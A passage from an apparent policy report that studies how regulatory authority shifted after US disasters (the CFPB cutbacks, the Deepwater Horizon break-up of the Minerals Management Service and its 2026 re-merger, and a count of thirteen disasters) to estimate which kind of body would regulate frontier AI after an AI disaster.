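Meanwhile, Republicans in Congress had cut the cap from 12% to 6.5% in the July 2025 budget law, using a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Some had wanted to cut it to zero, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that this broke the procedure's rules. Funding outside the annual budget had spared the Bureau a yearly fight over money, but one party could still change the formula in a single vote.

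| | Before the cutbacks | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,748 (January 2025) | 1,069 (July) |
| Funding cap | $823 million (2025, original formula) | $467 million |
| Money requested from the Fed, fiscal year | $729 million (2024) | $273 million |
| New enforcement cases | 8 to 56 a year | One since the new priorities took effect |

The staff figures come from a GAO report quoted in Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*. The last row comes from GAO's December 1, 2026 summary, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. The 2026 figure for requests is the total for the last three quarters of the fiscal year, because the Bureau received nothing in the first, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Fed transfers funds to CFPB for agency operations* (2026).

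GAO also found that the Bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. The only new case was against Synapse, a company that could not account for at least $60 million of customers' deposits. Popular Information criticizes the Bureau for fining Synapse $1, but Synapse was bankrupt, and even a token fine can let customers claim from a fund of penalties paid by other companies. Popular Information's other examples are stronger. In July 2025, for instance, the Bureau ended an order that required Navy Federal Credit Union to refund $80.2 million in overdraft fees.

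The Bureau told GAO that it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and stay within its legal authority. In *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*, Gradler (2026), the Bureau's deputy director, argues for keeping only 556 employees. Gradler says that Chopra expanded enforcement too far and that the new cap made cuts unavoidable, since pay accounted for $526 million of the Bureau's 2025 budget. That argument justifies some cuts, but the cap does not explain why the Bureau should halve its staff again. When Gradler wrote, the Bureau had 1,174 employees for 1,723 budgeted posts, and at the same average pay those employees would cost about $360 million. The plan would keep 77 of 523 posts in supervision and 50 of 254 in enforcement.

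Mark Paoletta replaced Vought as acting director in August, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Paoletta steps into temporary role of acting CFPB director* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee approved Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee for the permanent post, by 13 votes to 11 on September 17, according to Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson’s Nomination To Lead CFPB* (2026). His confirmation would remove the main obstacle to the layoffs that the July agreement created.

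The Fed's supervisory staff has also shrunk since 2025, but the Fed has lost far less of its supervisory work than the Bureau has lost of its own. Banks depend on the Fed for payments and emergency loans, so even banks that dislike its rules have reasons to want it intact. The Bureau's main beneficiaries are millions of borrowers, few of whom follow its budget.

The Dodd-Frank Act also helps explain why the courts could save the Bureau's jobs but not most of its enforcement. The act requires the Bureau to handle complaints and maintain certain offices, such as one for older Americans, but the inspector general notes that it sets no minimum number of examinations or investigations. A judge could therefore order the Bureau to keep its complaint line open, but had no legal standard for how many lenders it should examine. A law that gave an AI regulator only a general duty to test models would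 leave the same gap. A court could enforce a more specific duty, such as testing models before each major release.

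## After Deepwater Horizon: the break-up of the offshore oil regulator

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on April 20, 2010, while Congress was finishing the Dodd-Frank Act, and engineers stopped the leak days before President Obama signed that law. The same Congress passed no law to reorganize the regulation of offshore drilling. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar reorganized it by secretarial order, and in July 2026 one of his successors reversed much of that reorganization, also by order.

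### One agency with three jobs

Since 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), a bureau of the Interior Department with about 1,600 employees, had overseen oil and gas drilling in federal waters. It leased areas of seabed to companies, collected royalties on what they produced, and inspected their rigs and platforms. It also collected royalties from federal and Indian land.

The department had combined these jobs deliberately, as Carrigan explains in *Reform in Real Time*, a chapter of *Policy Shock*. The US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, had collected royalties so badly that an outside panel accused it of costing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. James Watt, then the interior secretary, moved royalty collection to a new bureau. He also gave it offshore leasing and safety, which the Survey and the Bureau of Land Management had split. The House Appropriations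 Committee approved, because the old division had caused neglect and duplication.

By 2010 the MMS had a poor reputation. In 2008 the department's inspector general had reported on an MMS office of about 50 people that collected royalties in oil and gas instead of cash. Nine employees had taken gifts from the industry, and two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. After the spill, critics from both parties accused the agency of lax oversight and of being too close to the companies.

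The usual diagnosis was a conflict of interest, since an agency that earns money from drilling has a reason not to slow it down. Federal offshore projects brought in about $6.5 billion in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of the Interior (DOI) Reorganization of Ocean Energy Programs*. Obama appointed a national commission on the spill, led by Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator, and William Reilly, who had run the Environmental Protection Agency under a Republican president. In their 2011 *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, they told a House committee that politicians had wanted lease revenue, companies had wanted quick permits, and the MMS had often put both ahead of safety. They also noted that the United States reported more offshore deaths per hour worked than Britain, Norway, Canada or Australia.

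### Carrigan's objection

Carrigan doubts that the three jobs interfered with one another in this way. The royalty staff worked mainly in Colorado and the drilling staff near the Gulf of Mexico. The two groups had different training and little contact, and auditors complained for years that they shared too little data. The office in the 2008 scandal belonged to the royalty division, so its misconduct was not evidence about the rig inspectors.

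He also found that few people had blamed the agency's combined roles before the spill. Several bills introduced between 2005 and 2009 would have reorganized the MMS, mostly to improve royalty collection, but none would have broken it up. One would have made it an independent agency, and another would have merged it with the office that managed drilling on land.

In Carrigan's account, the pressure to drill came from outside the Minerals Management Service (MMS). MMS officials testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at only one between 1996 and 2009. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases, and Presidents Bush and Obama both moved to open more of the seabed. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills." In *Captured by Disaster?* (2014), Carrigan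 observes that most commentators asked why the industry had captured the agency and gave less thought to the extent of the capture.

This argument is stronger for royalties than for leasing and safety, whose staff shared offices and depended on each other's work. In May 2010 the inspector general also reported that safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted gifts from companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. Carrigan's point about the royalty office therefore does not clear the inspectors, but separating leasing from safety would not stop inspectors from taking gifts. Better pay, ethics rules and outside scrutiny seem more likely to help.

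### The break-up by order

Salazar could split the MMS without Congress. A 1950 reorganization plan had given interior secretaries control over most of their bureaus' functions, and Congress had never passed a law establishing the agency.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 19, 2010 | Salazar orders the division of the MMS into three bodies |
| June 2010 | A temporary body, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, replaces the MMS |
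| October 2010 | The Office of Natural Resources Revenue opens under a different assistant secretary and takes over royalties |
| October 1, 2011 | The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) takes over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) takes over safety |

The royalty staff could move within months because they already worked separately. Splitting leasing from safety took almost a year and a half, and a task force identified 49 ways in which the two new bureaus would still depend on each other. Congress approved $29 million in emergency funding soon after the explosion, and the administration later asked for another $91 million.

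According to Carrigan, GAO found in July 2012 that BOEM and BSEE still shared a computer system and a New Orleans office. One senior official expected staff to "walk down the hall" to settle problems with colleagues in the other bureau. Interior officials told GAO that the initial change would not significantly alter how the bureaus worked.

BSEE had its own director and budget, which the safety staff had lacked inside the MMS. But it had the same legal powers as its predecessor and answered to the same assistant secretary as the leasing bureau. The break-up created new executive-branch bodies and moved little authority. A cabinet secretary could set up an AI safety office by order just as quickly, but it would have only the powers the department already held.

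Carrigan calls the break-up a symbolic reform but thinks it was useful because it changed little. It gave Salazar a response to the demand for action and left later officials free to choose a different structure once opinion had settled. Public alarm faded quickly. In Gallup's March 2011 poll, people who put economic growth ahead of the environment led by 18 percentage points, a slightly larger lead than a month before the explosion. But Carrigan's reasoning treats opinion before the spill as the better guide, and many people had preferred more drilling partly because they, like Obama, thought a large spill unlikely.

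### Why Congress passed no law

The House passed the Consolidated Land, Energy, and Aquatic Resources (CLEAR) Act on July 30, 2010, by 209 votes to 193. Its sponsor originally wrote it to combine the MMS with the office that managed drilling on land. After the spill, the House rewrote it to put Salazar's three-way split into law, with one agency for leasing on land and at sea, one for safety and one for revenue.

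Besides reorganizing the regulator, the bill would have removed the $75 million limit on what a company could owe for damage from an offshore spill, charged a fee of $2 on each barrel of oil from federal leases, and guaranteed $900 million a year for land conservation.

The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats and their allies held 59 seats. Majority Leader Harry Reid offered his own version with energy subsidies added. Republicans opposed unlimited liability, as did two Democrats from oil states, Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Mark Begich of Alaska, who feared that smaller companies could not buy insurance. Reid postponed the vote on August 3, and the Senate never held it.

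The wider package probably failed because of the liability dispute. The reorganization itself was not the obstacle, since in June the Senate energy committee had unanimously approved a narrower bill with separate bureaus for leasing, regulation and revenue. Fading press attention also made a compromise less likely. Carrigan counted 20 articles on offshore oil and gas in the New York Times and Washington Post in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, but by August coverage was falling back toward its usual level. Salazar's order had also made the law seem less urgent.

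Later attempts failed too. In 2013 the Republican House passed a bill that would have written a similar division into law, but the bill also expanded drilling, and the Democratic Senate did not take it up. An AI bill that created a new agency but also included disputed rules on company liability could stall in the same way, even if both parties wanted the agency.

### The safety authority that the commission wanted

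The national commission reported in January 2011, after the Senate had dropped its bill. Reilly called the break-up "a move to the good" but "not enough", according to the public radio station KUNC (2011). The commission wanted Congress to create an Offshore Safety Authority.

| | The commission's authority | BSEE |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Its own statute | Secretarial order |
| Head | Fixed term that cuts across presidencies | Director whom the interior secretary appoints and can replace |
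| Position | Independent agency within the Interior Department | Bureau under the same assistant secretary as BOEM |
| Scope | All offshore energy safety, including work done by the Coast Guard and the pipeline regulator | The safety work of the MMS |
| Funding | Regular payments from the industry | Annual budget, partly offset by fees |

Salazar could not have created this authority alone, because he had no power to take work from the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, or from pipeline regulators in the Department of Transportation. Graham and Reilly also told Congress that a fixed term needed a statute to be effective. They wanted industry to fund the authority so that later Congresses would have less reason to cut its budget as public attention faded. The Oil Spill Commission noted that inspection fees then covered only about 3% of the temporary bureau's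 budget.

A fixed term might not have protected the director for long, since President Trump removed the head of the Transportation Security Administration before his fixed term ended. The statute would probably have mattered more, because a later secretary could not have merged the authority with the leasing bureau without going back to Congress.

The commission also criticized Congress's committees. Several in each chamber claimed some authority over offshore energy, but none was specifically responsible for overseeing safety separately from production and revenue. The commission recommended that each chamber assign that work to one committee and hold a hearing on it every year.

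### The Center for Offshore Safety

Graham and Reilly also asked the oil industry to set up a safety institute like INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body. They wanted the institute's staff and experts on loan from companies to inspect operators and share their findings, and they suggested that companies report their scores to their boards and insurers. They warned against putting it inside the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying group, which had a record of opposing new safety regulation.

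Two months later API announced that the industry would fund such a body, and the Center for Offshore Safety opened inside API in October 2011.

The Center has much less power than INPO. It mainly approves the auditors who check companies' safety management systems, which are written plans for identifying and controlling hazards. Each company hires and pays its own auditor. The Center publishes combined safety data and guidance, but it does not send its own teams to grade each rig, and no industry insurer uses such grades to set premiums. It also can't stop a company from drilling.

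Most of its influence comes from government rules. A 2010 rule made the audits compulsory but let companies use their own qualified staff. In 2013 BSEE required companies to use accredited, independent auditors instead. The audit reports go to BSEE, which can order a company to fix any problems the audits find.

The industry did more when the government made it a condition of drilling. In May 2010 Interior suspended new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. A federal judge found the suspension too broad, and Interior replaced it with one that had nearly the same effect. Interior lifted the ban in October after imposing new conditions, but companies still had to show they could contain a blowout. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell founded a company to build containment equipment. Noble Energy won the first new deepwater permit in February 2011, partly because it could use a capping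 system from another industry group.

### Safety rules and enforcement

Most of the early safety rules came before the split between leasing and safety, so they are poor evidence that the split worked. In June 2010 the MMS told companies to have chief executives certify their operations and to test their drilling equipment more thoroughly. A court struck down that directive because the agency had skipped the legally required public comment. By then the temporary bureau had issued a drilling safety rule that included many of the same requirements. A second rule in October 2010 made safety management systems compulsory. The MMS had begun work on this in 2006, but Carrigan credits the spill with making it a requirement.

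BSEE's main contribution was the well-control rule, which governs how companies keep oil and gas from escaping a well. Much of the rule concerns the blowout preventer, the device that failed on the Deepwater Horizon. It is a stack of valves on top of the well that should seal it in an emergency.

| Year | President | Main changes to the well-control rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Obama | Stronger blowout preventers, checks by outside engineers whom BSEE had approved, and live monitoring of risky wells from shore |
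| 2019 | Trump | No need for BSEE to approve the outside engineers, more freedom over monitoring, and 21 days between some equipment tests instead of 14 |
| 2023 | Biden | Preventers able to close and seal the well at all times within its design limits, and reports of equipment failures sent directly to BSEE |

The 2023 version of the safety rules restored only some of what the 2019 version had removed. The rules have changed with each administration since 2016, but each change took years because BSEE had to propose it and consider public comments. The interior secretary could rearrange the bureaus faster, with a signature.

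Enforcement changed less. When the rig exploded, the regulator could fine a company at most $35,000 a day for each violation, while a deepwater rig cost several hundred thousand dollars a day to run. The Interior Department could raise the limit for inflation, but a larger increase required a new law.

BSEE also tried to hold contractors responsible. Contractors did much of the dangerous work offshore, but the MMS had dealt mainly with the company that held the lease. In October 2011 BSEE cited Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, and Halliburton, which had supplied the cement for the well. After an explosion killed three workers on another Gulf platform in 2012, prosecutors charged contractors with breaking the offshore safety regulations. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that those regulations did not apply to contractors.

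Audits of the agency were mixed at best. In late 2010 the commission called inspectors' training "inadequate and unacceptable", according to ProPublica. In 2016 GAO reported that BSEE's internal restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

No US offshore well has since caused a spill nearly as large, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because such accidents are so rare that a poor regulator can look successful for decades. Offshore oil operations in federal waters spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years before 2010, and the 2010 disaster alone released about 4.9 million.

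### The merger of 2026

On April 3, 2026, Interior announced that it would combine BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration. AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026) notes that the name resembles that of the old MMS. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on July 10 (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026).

In the Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Burgum argued that the two bureaus had duplicate managers, computer systems and support staff although they already shared offices in New Orleans, California and Alaska. He thus used the bureaus' limited separation after 2011 as a reason to merge them. The National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore companies, agreed that two overlapping agencies could cause delays and inconsistent decisions.

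Burgum also wrote that reviews of the disaster had traced its root causes mainly to the companies, not to the organization of the MMS. The commission did blame management failures at BP, Halliburton and Transocean, but it found that federal rules had not addressed several key causes of the blowout and that regulators lacked the resources or expertise to address others. It wanted a more independent safety regulator.

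Opponents of the merger expect the safety staff to face the old pressures again. Northey and Stevenson (2026) report in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* that senior Democrats asked for an investigation two days before Burgum signed. The merger also reverses the department's recent policy. Schuler (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* that in 2023 the department moved safety oversight of offshore wind from BOEM to BSEE to make the division between the two agencies clearer.

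The department promised "no regulatory rollbacks", according to Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*, and the order kept all existing regulations in force. The agency's workload and budget may matter more than the rules. A 2025 law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf over the coming decades, but Energy Central's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* reports that the department's 2027 budget would cut the merged agency's staff and funding. In 2025 inspectors carried out about 12,000 inspections, nearly all on oil and gas structures.

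The merged agency has also lost its first leader. Patteson (2026), in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*, reported in August that Matt Giacona, the acting director, would leave in early September for Halliburton, one of the companies the commission had blamed for the 2010 blowout.

Part of Salazar's reform survives. The order keeps the revenue office separate, citing conflicts of interest. According to Carrigan, this separation already existed in practice inside the MMS.

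In early December 2026 the new agency's structure was not yet settled. The order gives its director until April 2027 to decide it, including who has authority over safety enforcement, and until July 2027 to report on improvements to inspections.

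## A wider set of disasters and a count of outcomes

After the four disasters described so far, authority went mainly to an existing commission, a new cabinet department, the Federal Reserve and new bureaus of the Interior Department. Four outcomes this different don't give a useful base rate. The four are also a poor sample because they are among the best-known disasters in recent American history.

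### Why famous disasters are a biased sample

Some disasters are famous partly because they produced institutions. Air travelers deal with the TSA every day, so September 11 comes to mind quickly as a disaster that changed the government. Few people would think first of a train derailment after which Congress passed no law. A forecaster who works from memory will therefore overestimate how often disasters create agencies.

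Political scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they had the outcome being explained. Suppose 40 disasters occurred and 10 led to new agencies. A historian who studied only those 10 would find an agency every time, although the true rate was 25%. If the public had been angry at a company in eight of the 10, the historian might conclude that anger led to the agencies, even if it was just as common in the other 30. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes tested the arguments of three respected studies on cases chosen without regard to their outcome, and reached a different conclusion each time.

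Research on disasters has the same weakness. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call it a "commonplace assertion" among scholars that new regulatory laws follow crises. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), the concluding chapter of *Policy Shock*, acknowledges that the book studied cases in which some regulatory change typically did follow, because the aim was to learn how change happens, not whether it does. The chapter suggests that mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant regulatory change.

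Choosing disasters by a rule that doesn't depend on the result can reduce the bias. The rule here includes events since 1950 that led to a national inquiry or to a federal bill that at least passed a congressional committee. The sample can therefore include disasters after which Congress did nothing. Some bias remains, since an inquiry is already a sign that officials took the event seriously.

Nine more American disasters that meet the rule appear below, but the list is incomplete. Other cases would have shifted the results in different directions. After the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal, New York, in the 1970s, Congress gave the cleanup to the existing Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, Congress abolished an independent regulator and created the Office of Thrift Supervision inside the Treasury.

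### Nine more American disasters

**Grand Canyon, 1956.** On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Two collisions between military and civilian aircraft followed in spring 1958, and President Eisenhower asked Congress for a single agency to manage the airspace. He signed the Federal Aviation Act that August. The Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), opened on December 31, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*.

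**Bhopal, 1984.** A Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed more than 2,000 people before the leak was under control. A smaller leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, in August 1985 showed Americans that they faced a similar danger. In October 1986 Congress required companies to report the hazardous chemicals they stored and released, and gave the EPA the main role in collecting and publishing the data on releases.

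**Challenger, 1986.** The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. President Reagan appointed a commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, which blamed a faulty seal and the way the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) had handled warnings about it. NASA set up a safety office that reported to its administrator, but no outside body gained power over its launches.

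**Exxon Valdez, 1989.** The tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, credits public outrage with ending a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. The Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 required new tankers to have double hulls and gave the Coast Guard power to review shipowners' spill response plans.

**Enron, 2001.** The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts in accounts that its auditor had approved. WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted to an even larger accounting fraud the following June, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month later. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors, who had until then largely supervised one another. It also gave more power to the SEC, which appoints the board's members and approves its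 rules.

**Hurricane Katrina, 2005.** Katrina flooded most of New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people. Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* notes that the work Congress gave back to FEMA in October 2006 included preparing for disasters.

**Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019.** Two new Boeing airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led the flight control software to push their noses down. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the plane's safety certification. A December 2020 law kept this system but gave the FAA more control over who did the work and let it fine managers who interfered with the work.

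**Colonial Pipeline, 2021.** In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The company shut down its pipeline, a major source of fuel for the East Coast, for several days. Within three weeks the TSA, which already had authority over pipeline security, replaced part of its voluntary guidance with an order to report cyberattacks. In March 2022 Congress told another agency in the Department of Homeland Security to write reporting rules for critical infrastructure generally.

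**East Palestine, 2023.** A Norfolk Southern freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and officials burned off some of its cargo because they feared an explosion. Ohio's senators, Democrat Sherrod Brown and Republican J.D. Vance, introduced a rail safety bill. A Senate committee approved it in May 2023, but that Congress ended without a vote by the full Senate. The Federal Railroad Administration remained in charge of rail safety.

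### Fukushima as a foreign contrast

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Japan's nuclear regulator was then part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The government first proposed moving it to the environment ministry, but opposition parties, which controlled the upper house of parliament, wanted a more independent commission. A law passed in June 2012 created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has five members serving fixed terms and opened that September.

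The United States had separated the promotion of nuclear power from its safety regulation in 1974, five years before Three Mile Island. Carter could therefore keep an independent regulator, while Japan had to create one after Fukushima. The comparison suggests that the institutions in place before a disaster explain much of what follows, and that a new independent regulator is more likely where the existing one is too close to the industry. But Japan is a single case from a parliamentary system, so the American base rates below exclude it.

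### Who held authority three years later

Three years gives most new laws time to take effect while the link to the disaster is still clear. Times in the table run from the disaster to the signing or issue of the main legal instrument. For the financial crisis, the starting point is Lehman's failure, and for the 737 MAX it is the second crash.

| Disaster | Main holder of authority three years later | Outcome | Legal instrument | Time taken |
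|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Canyon, 1956 | Federal Aviation Agency | New executive-branch body | Statute | 26 months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Empowered existing agency | Reorganization plan | About 15 months |
| Bhopal, 1984 | EPA | Empowered existing agency | Statute | 22 months |
| Challenger, 1986 | NASA | No lasting change | Internal order | 5 months |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Coast Guard | Empowered existing agency | Statute | 17 months |
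| September 11, 2001 | Department of Homeland Security | New executive-branch body | Statute | 14 months |
| Enron, 2001 | SEC | Empowered existing agency | Statute | 8 months |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | FEMA | Empowered existing agency | Statute | 13 months |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Federal Reserve | Empowered existing agency | Statute | 22 months |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | New executive-branch body | Secretarial order | 1 month |
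| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | FAA | Empowered existing agency | Statute | 21 months |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | TSA | Empowered existing agency | Agency directive | 3 weeks |
| East Palestine, 2023 | Federal Railroad Administration | No lasting change | None | None |
| *Fukushima, 2011 (Japan)* | *Nuclear Regulation Authority* | *New independent regulator* | *Statute* | *15 months* |

The eight American statutes took between 8 and 26 months, with a median of 19. Salazar and the TSA acted within a month because they used powers they already had. After an AI disaster, the agencies that already had some authority would therefore probably be the ones to act for the first year or more, whatever Congress decided later.

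### Counting by disaster and by new body

The simplest count gives each of the 13 American disasters the one outcome listed in the table above. Since a disaster can have several outcomes, a second count includes, for each outcome, every disaster in which it occurred. September 11, for example, also strengthened the FBI and the NSA.

A different approach is to count the new bodies instead of the disasters. To qualify, a body must be permanent, must date from within five years of the disaster, and must be able to require something of companies or other agencies. This leaves out bodies that mainly advise or collect information, such as the privacy oversight board and the Office of Financial Research. Twelve bodies remain:

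- Grand Canyon: the Federal Aviation Agency
- Three Mile Island: INPO
- September 11: the TSA, the Department of Homeland Security and the director of national intelligence
- Enron: the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board
- The financial crisis: the Financial Stability Oversight Council and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau
- Deepwater Horizon: the bureaus for leasing and for safety, the revenue office, and the industry's Center for Offshore Safety

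| Outcome | Main result, out of 13 disasters | Occurred at all, out of 13 disasters | Share of 12 new bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New independent regulator | 0 | 2 (15%) | 2 (17%) |
| New executive-branch body | 3 (23%) | 4 (31%) | 8 (67%) |
| Empowered existing agency | 8 (62%) | 9 (69%) | Does not apply |
| Industry self-regulator | 0 | 2 (15%) | 2 (17%) |
| No lasting change | 2 (15%) | 2 (15%) | Does not apply |

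The rate for new executive-branch bodies rises from 23% in the first count to 67% in the last. The last count leaves out the most common outcome, a stronger existing agency, because that outcome creates no new body. It also gives more weight to disasters that produced many bodies. Deepwater Horizon accounts for a third of the list, although Salazar's break-up of the Minerals Management Service moved little authority. The laws that followed Exxon Valdez and the 737 MAX crashes are not on the list.

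The count by disaster is the better starting point for predicting who would be in charge of frontier AI, and it suggests that an existing agency is more likely. If Congress or the president had already decided to create a new body, the count of bodies would be the better guide, and it suggests that an office under the president is more likely.

An independent regulator held the main authority after three of the 13 disasters (23%): the NRC after Three Mile Island, the SEC after Enron and the Federal Reserve after the financial crisis. All three regulators existed before the disasters. Frontier AI has no regulator of this kind, so 23% would be a misleading estimate of the chance that one would hold the main authority after an AI disaster.

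### Doubtful classifications

With 13 cases, each reclassification moves a rate by about eight percentage points, and several of the classifications are open to argument.

The Federal Aviation Agency belonged to the executive branch. The *Federal Aviation Act of 1958* put one administrator in charge, whom the president could dismiss at any time. The five-year term now in the U.S. Code's *49 USC 106* applies only to people appointed after August 1994. The FAA's own history says the 1958 act divided the government's work on aviation between "two independent agencies", the Federal Aviation Agency and the Civil Aeronautics Board. "Independent" there means outside any cabinet department. The Board was closer to a classic independent regulator, but it already existed and kept the job of regulating airlines' routes and fares.

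Enron is harder to classify because the new accounting board has five members with fixed terms, and its inspections were the most visible change. The table lists the SEC because the SEC controls the board and also regulates the audited companies. Counting both the aviation agency and the accounting board as new independent regulators would raise the rate of such regulators from zero to 15%.

Katrina could also count as no lasting change, as Balleisen and colleagues suggest, because FEMA stayed in the same department and gained little power over anyone else. Reclassifying both Katrina and Enron would lower the share for existing agencies from 62% to 46%, which would still be the largest share but no longer a majority.

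The three-year cutoff also affects the count. Balleisen (2014) notes in the conference presentation *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board, an independent body that investigates accidents but cannot regulate companies, six years after Bhopal. A longer cutoff would also capture reversals, such as the 2026 merger of the two offshore bureaus.

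### A small-sample estimate

None of the 13 American disasters in the sample made a new independent regulator the main holder of authority, but the next one still could. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that an outcome will occur next time as (k+1)/(n+2), where k is the number of times it has occurred in n cases. This in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With k = 0 and n = 13, the estimate is 1/15, or about 7%.

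The uncertainty is large. If each disaster had a 10% chance of leading to a new independent regulator, 13 disasters in a row would lead to none about a quarter of the time (0.9^13 ≈ 0.25). Even at 20%, this would happen about 5% of the time. Laplace's formula assumes that every probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely before any evidence. On that assumption, there is a 95% chance that the true probability lies between 0.2% and 23%.

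The same method gives 60% (range 35% to 82%) for an empowered existing agency and 27% (range 8% to 51%) for a new executive-branch body. These ranges overlap, so the sample supports the ranking only weakly. The formula treats each outcome as a separate yes-or-no question, so its five estimates add up to 120%. A version for five mutually exclusive outcomes, (k+1)/(n+5), gives 50% for an existing agency and 6% for a new independent regulator.

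These ranges account only for the small number of cases, not for doubts about classification or changes in the law since the disasters. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably can't protect members of a new AI commission from removal as it did with the older commissions, so the 7% may be too high for a traditional independent regulator.

### What scholars of disaster policy have found

The evidence that disasters lead to reform is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Birkland speaks only of "potential" focusing events. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, explains that nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract. Many disasters don't mobilize people enough to change the agenda. Even a new law may only send more money to existing institutions, without any review of whether their policies work. This fits the high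 count for empowered agencies, which therefore shouldn't be treated as a record of successful reform.

DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a single event is rarely enough to bring change and that experience has to build up. Several cases fit. Congress acted on air traffic only after the collisions of 1958, and on accounting only after WorldCom. A second leak followed Bhopal, and it took two crashes to ground the 737 MAX worldwide. But Exxon Valdez and September 11 show that one event can be enough if the damage is severe and visible.

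In Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster*, one condition for turning attention into policy is that ideas already exist for officials to use. The aviation agency is an example. Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to study aviation facilities in February 1956, four months before the Grand Canyon collision. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*, Curtis's interim report of April 1957 recommended a temporary board to modernize the airways. *Air Law*, a law review note on the 1958 act, records that his main report the next month proposed an independent aviation agency by 1959. The collisions determined when Congress acted on a plan that already existed. Warren's 2007 proposal for a consumer regulator played a similar part after the financial crisis.

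Political strength also affects which agencies gain or lose. In his article on homeland security, Birkland argues that the emergency response on September 11 went reasonably well and gave little reason to move FEMA into the Department of Homeland Security. But FEMA, he says, was less able than the FBI or the CIA to rally supporters against the move.

The most direct test of whether disasters change legislators' votes found that representatives were, on average, less likely to take the pro-environment side on bills tied to disasters. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, studied House votes after five disasters, including Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Exxon Valdez. *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), a news summary of the study, says he compared 15 bills from the direct aftermath with the votes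 on 380 pieces of environmental legislation between 1973 and 2002. Liberals from the Northeast were the most likely to shift toward the pro-environment side.

This doesn't prove that disasters make legislators hostile to regulation. Kahn points out that environmentalists may propose more ambitious bills after a disaster, which would draw more opposition. His data also cover only votes that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, considered important, so they can leave out measures that nearly everyone supported.

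The votes after Three Mile Island show the difference. The House rejected a six-month moratorium on construction permits for new reactors by 254 to 135, and a ban on licensing reactors in states without an approved evacuation plan by 235 to 147. But it voted 350 to 10 to give the NRC another $5 million to train on-site inspectors, a vote outside Kahn's sample. Members who would not stop the industry's growth were willing to pay for more inspectors at an existing agency.

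Evidence from other countries also suggests that the size of a disaster alone is a poor predictor of reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries over eight years. Countries with more frequent or more damaging floods, storms and other natural hazards did not generally improve their disaster policies more than others. The governments rated their own progress, and the study is only indirect evidence about AI because it did not cover industrial accidents or attacks.

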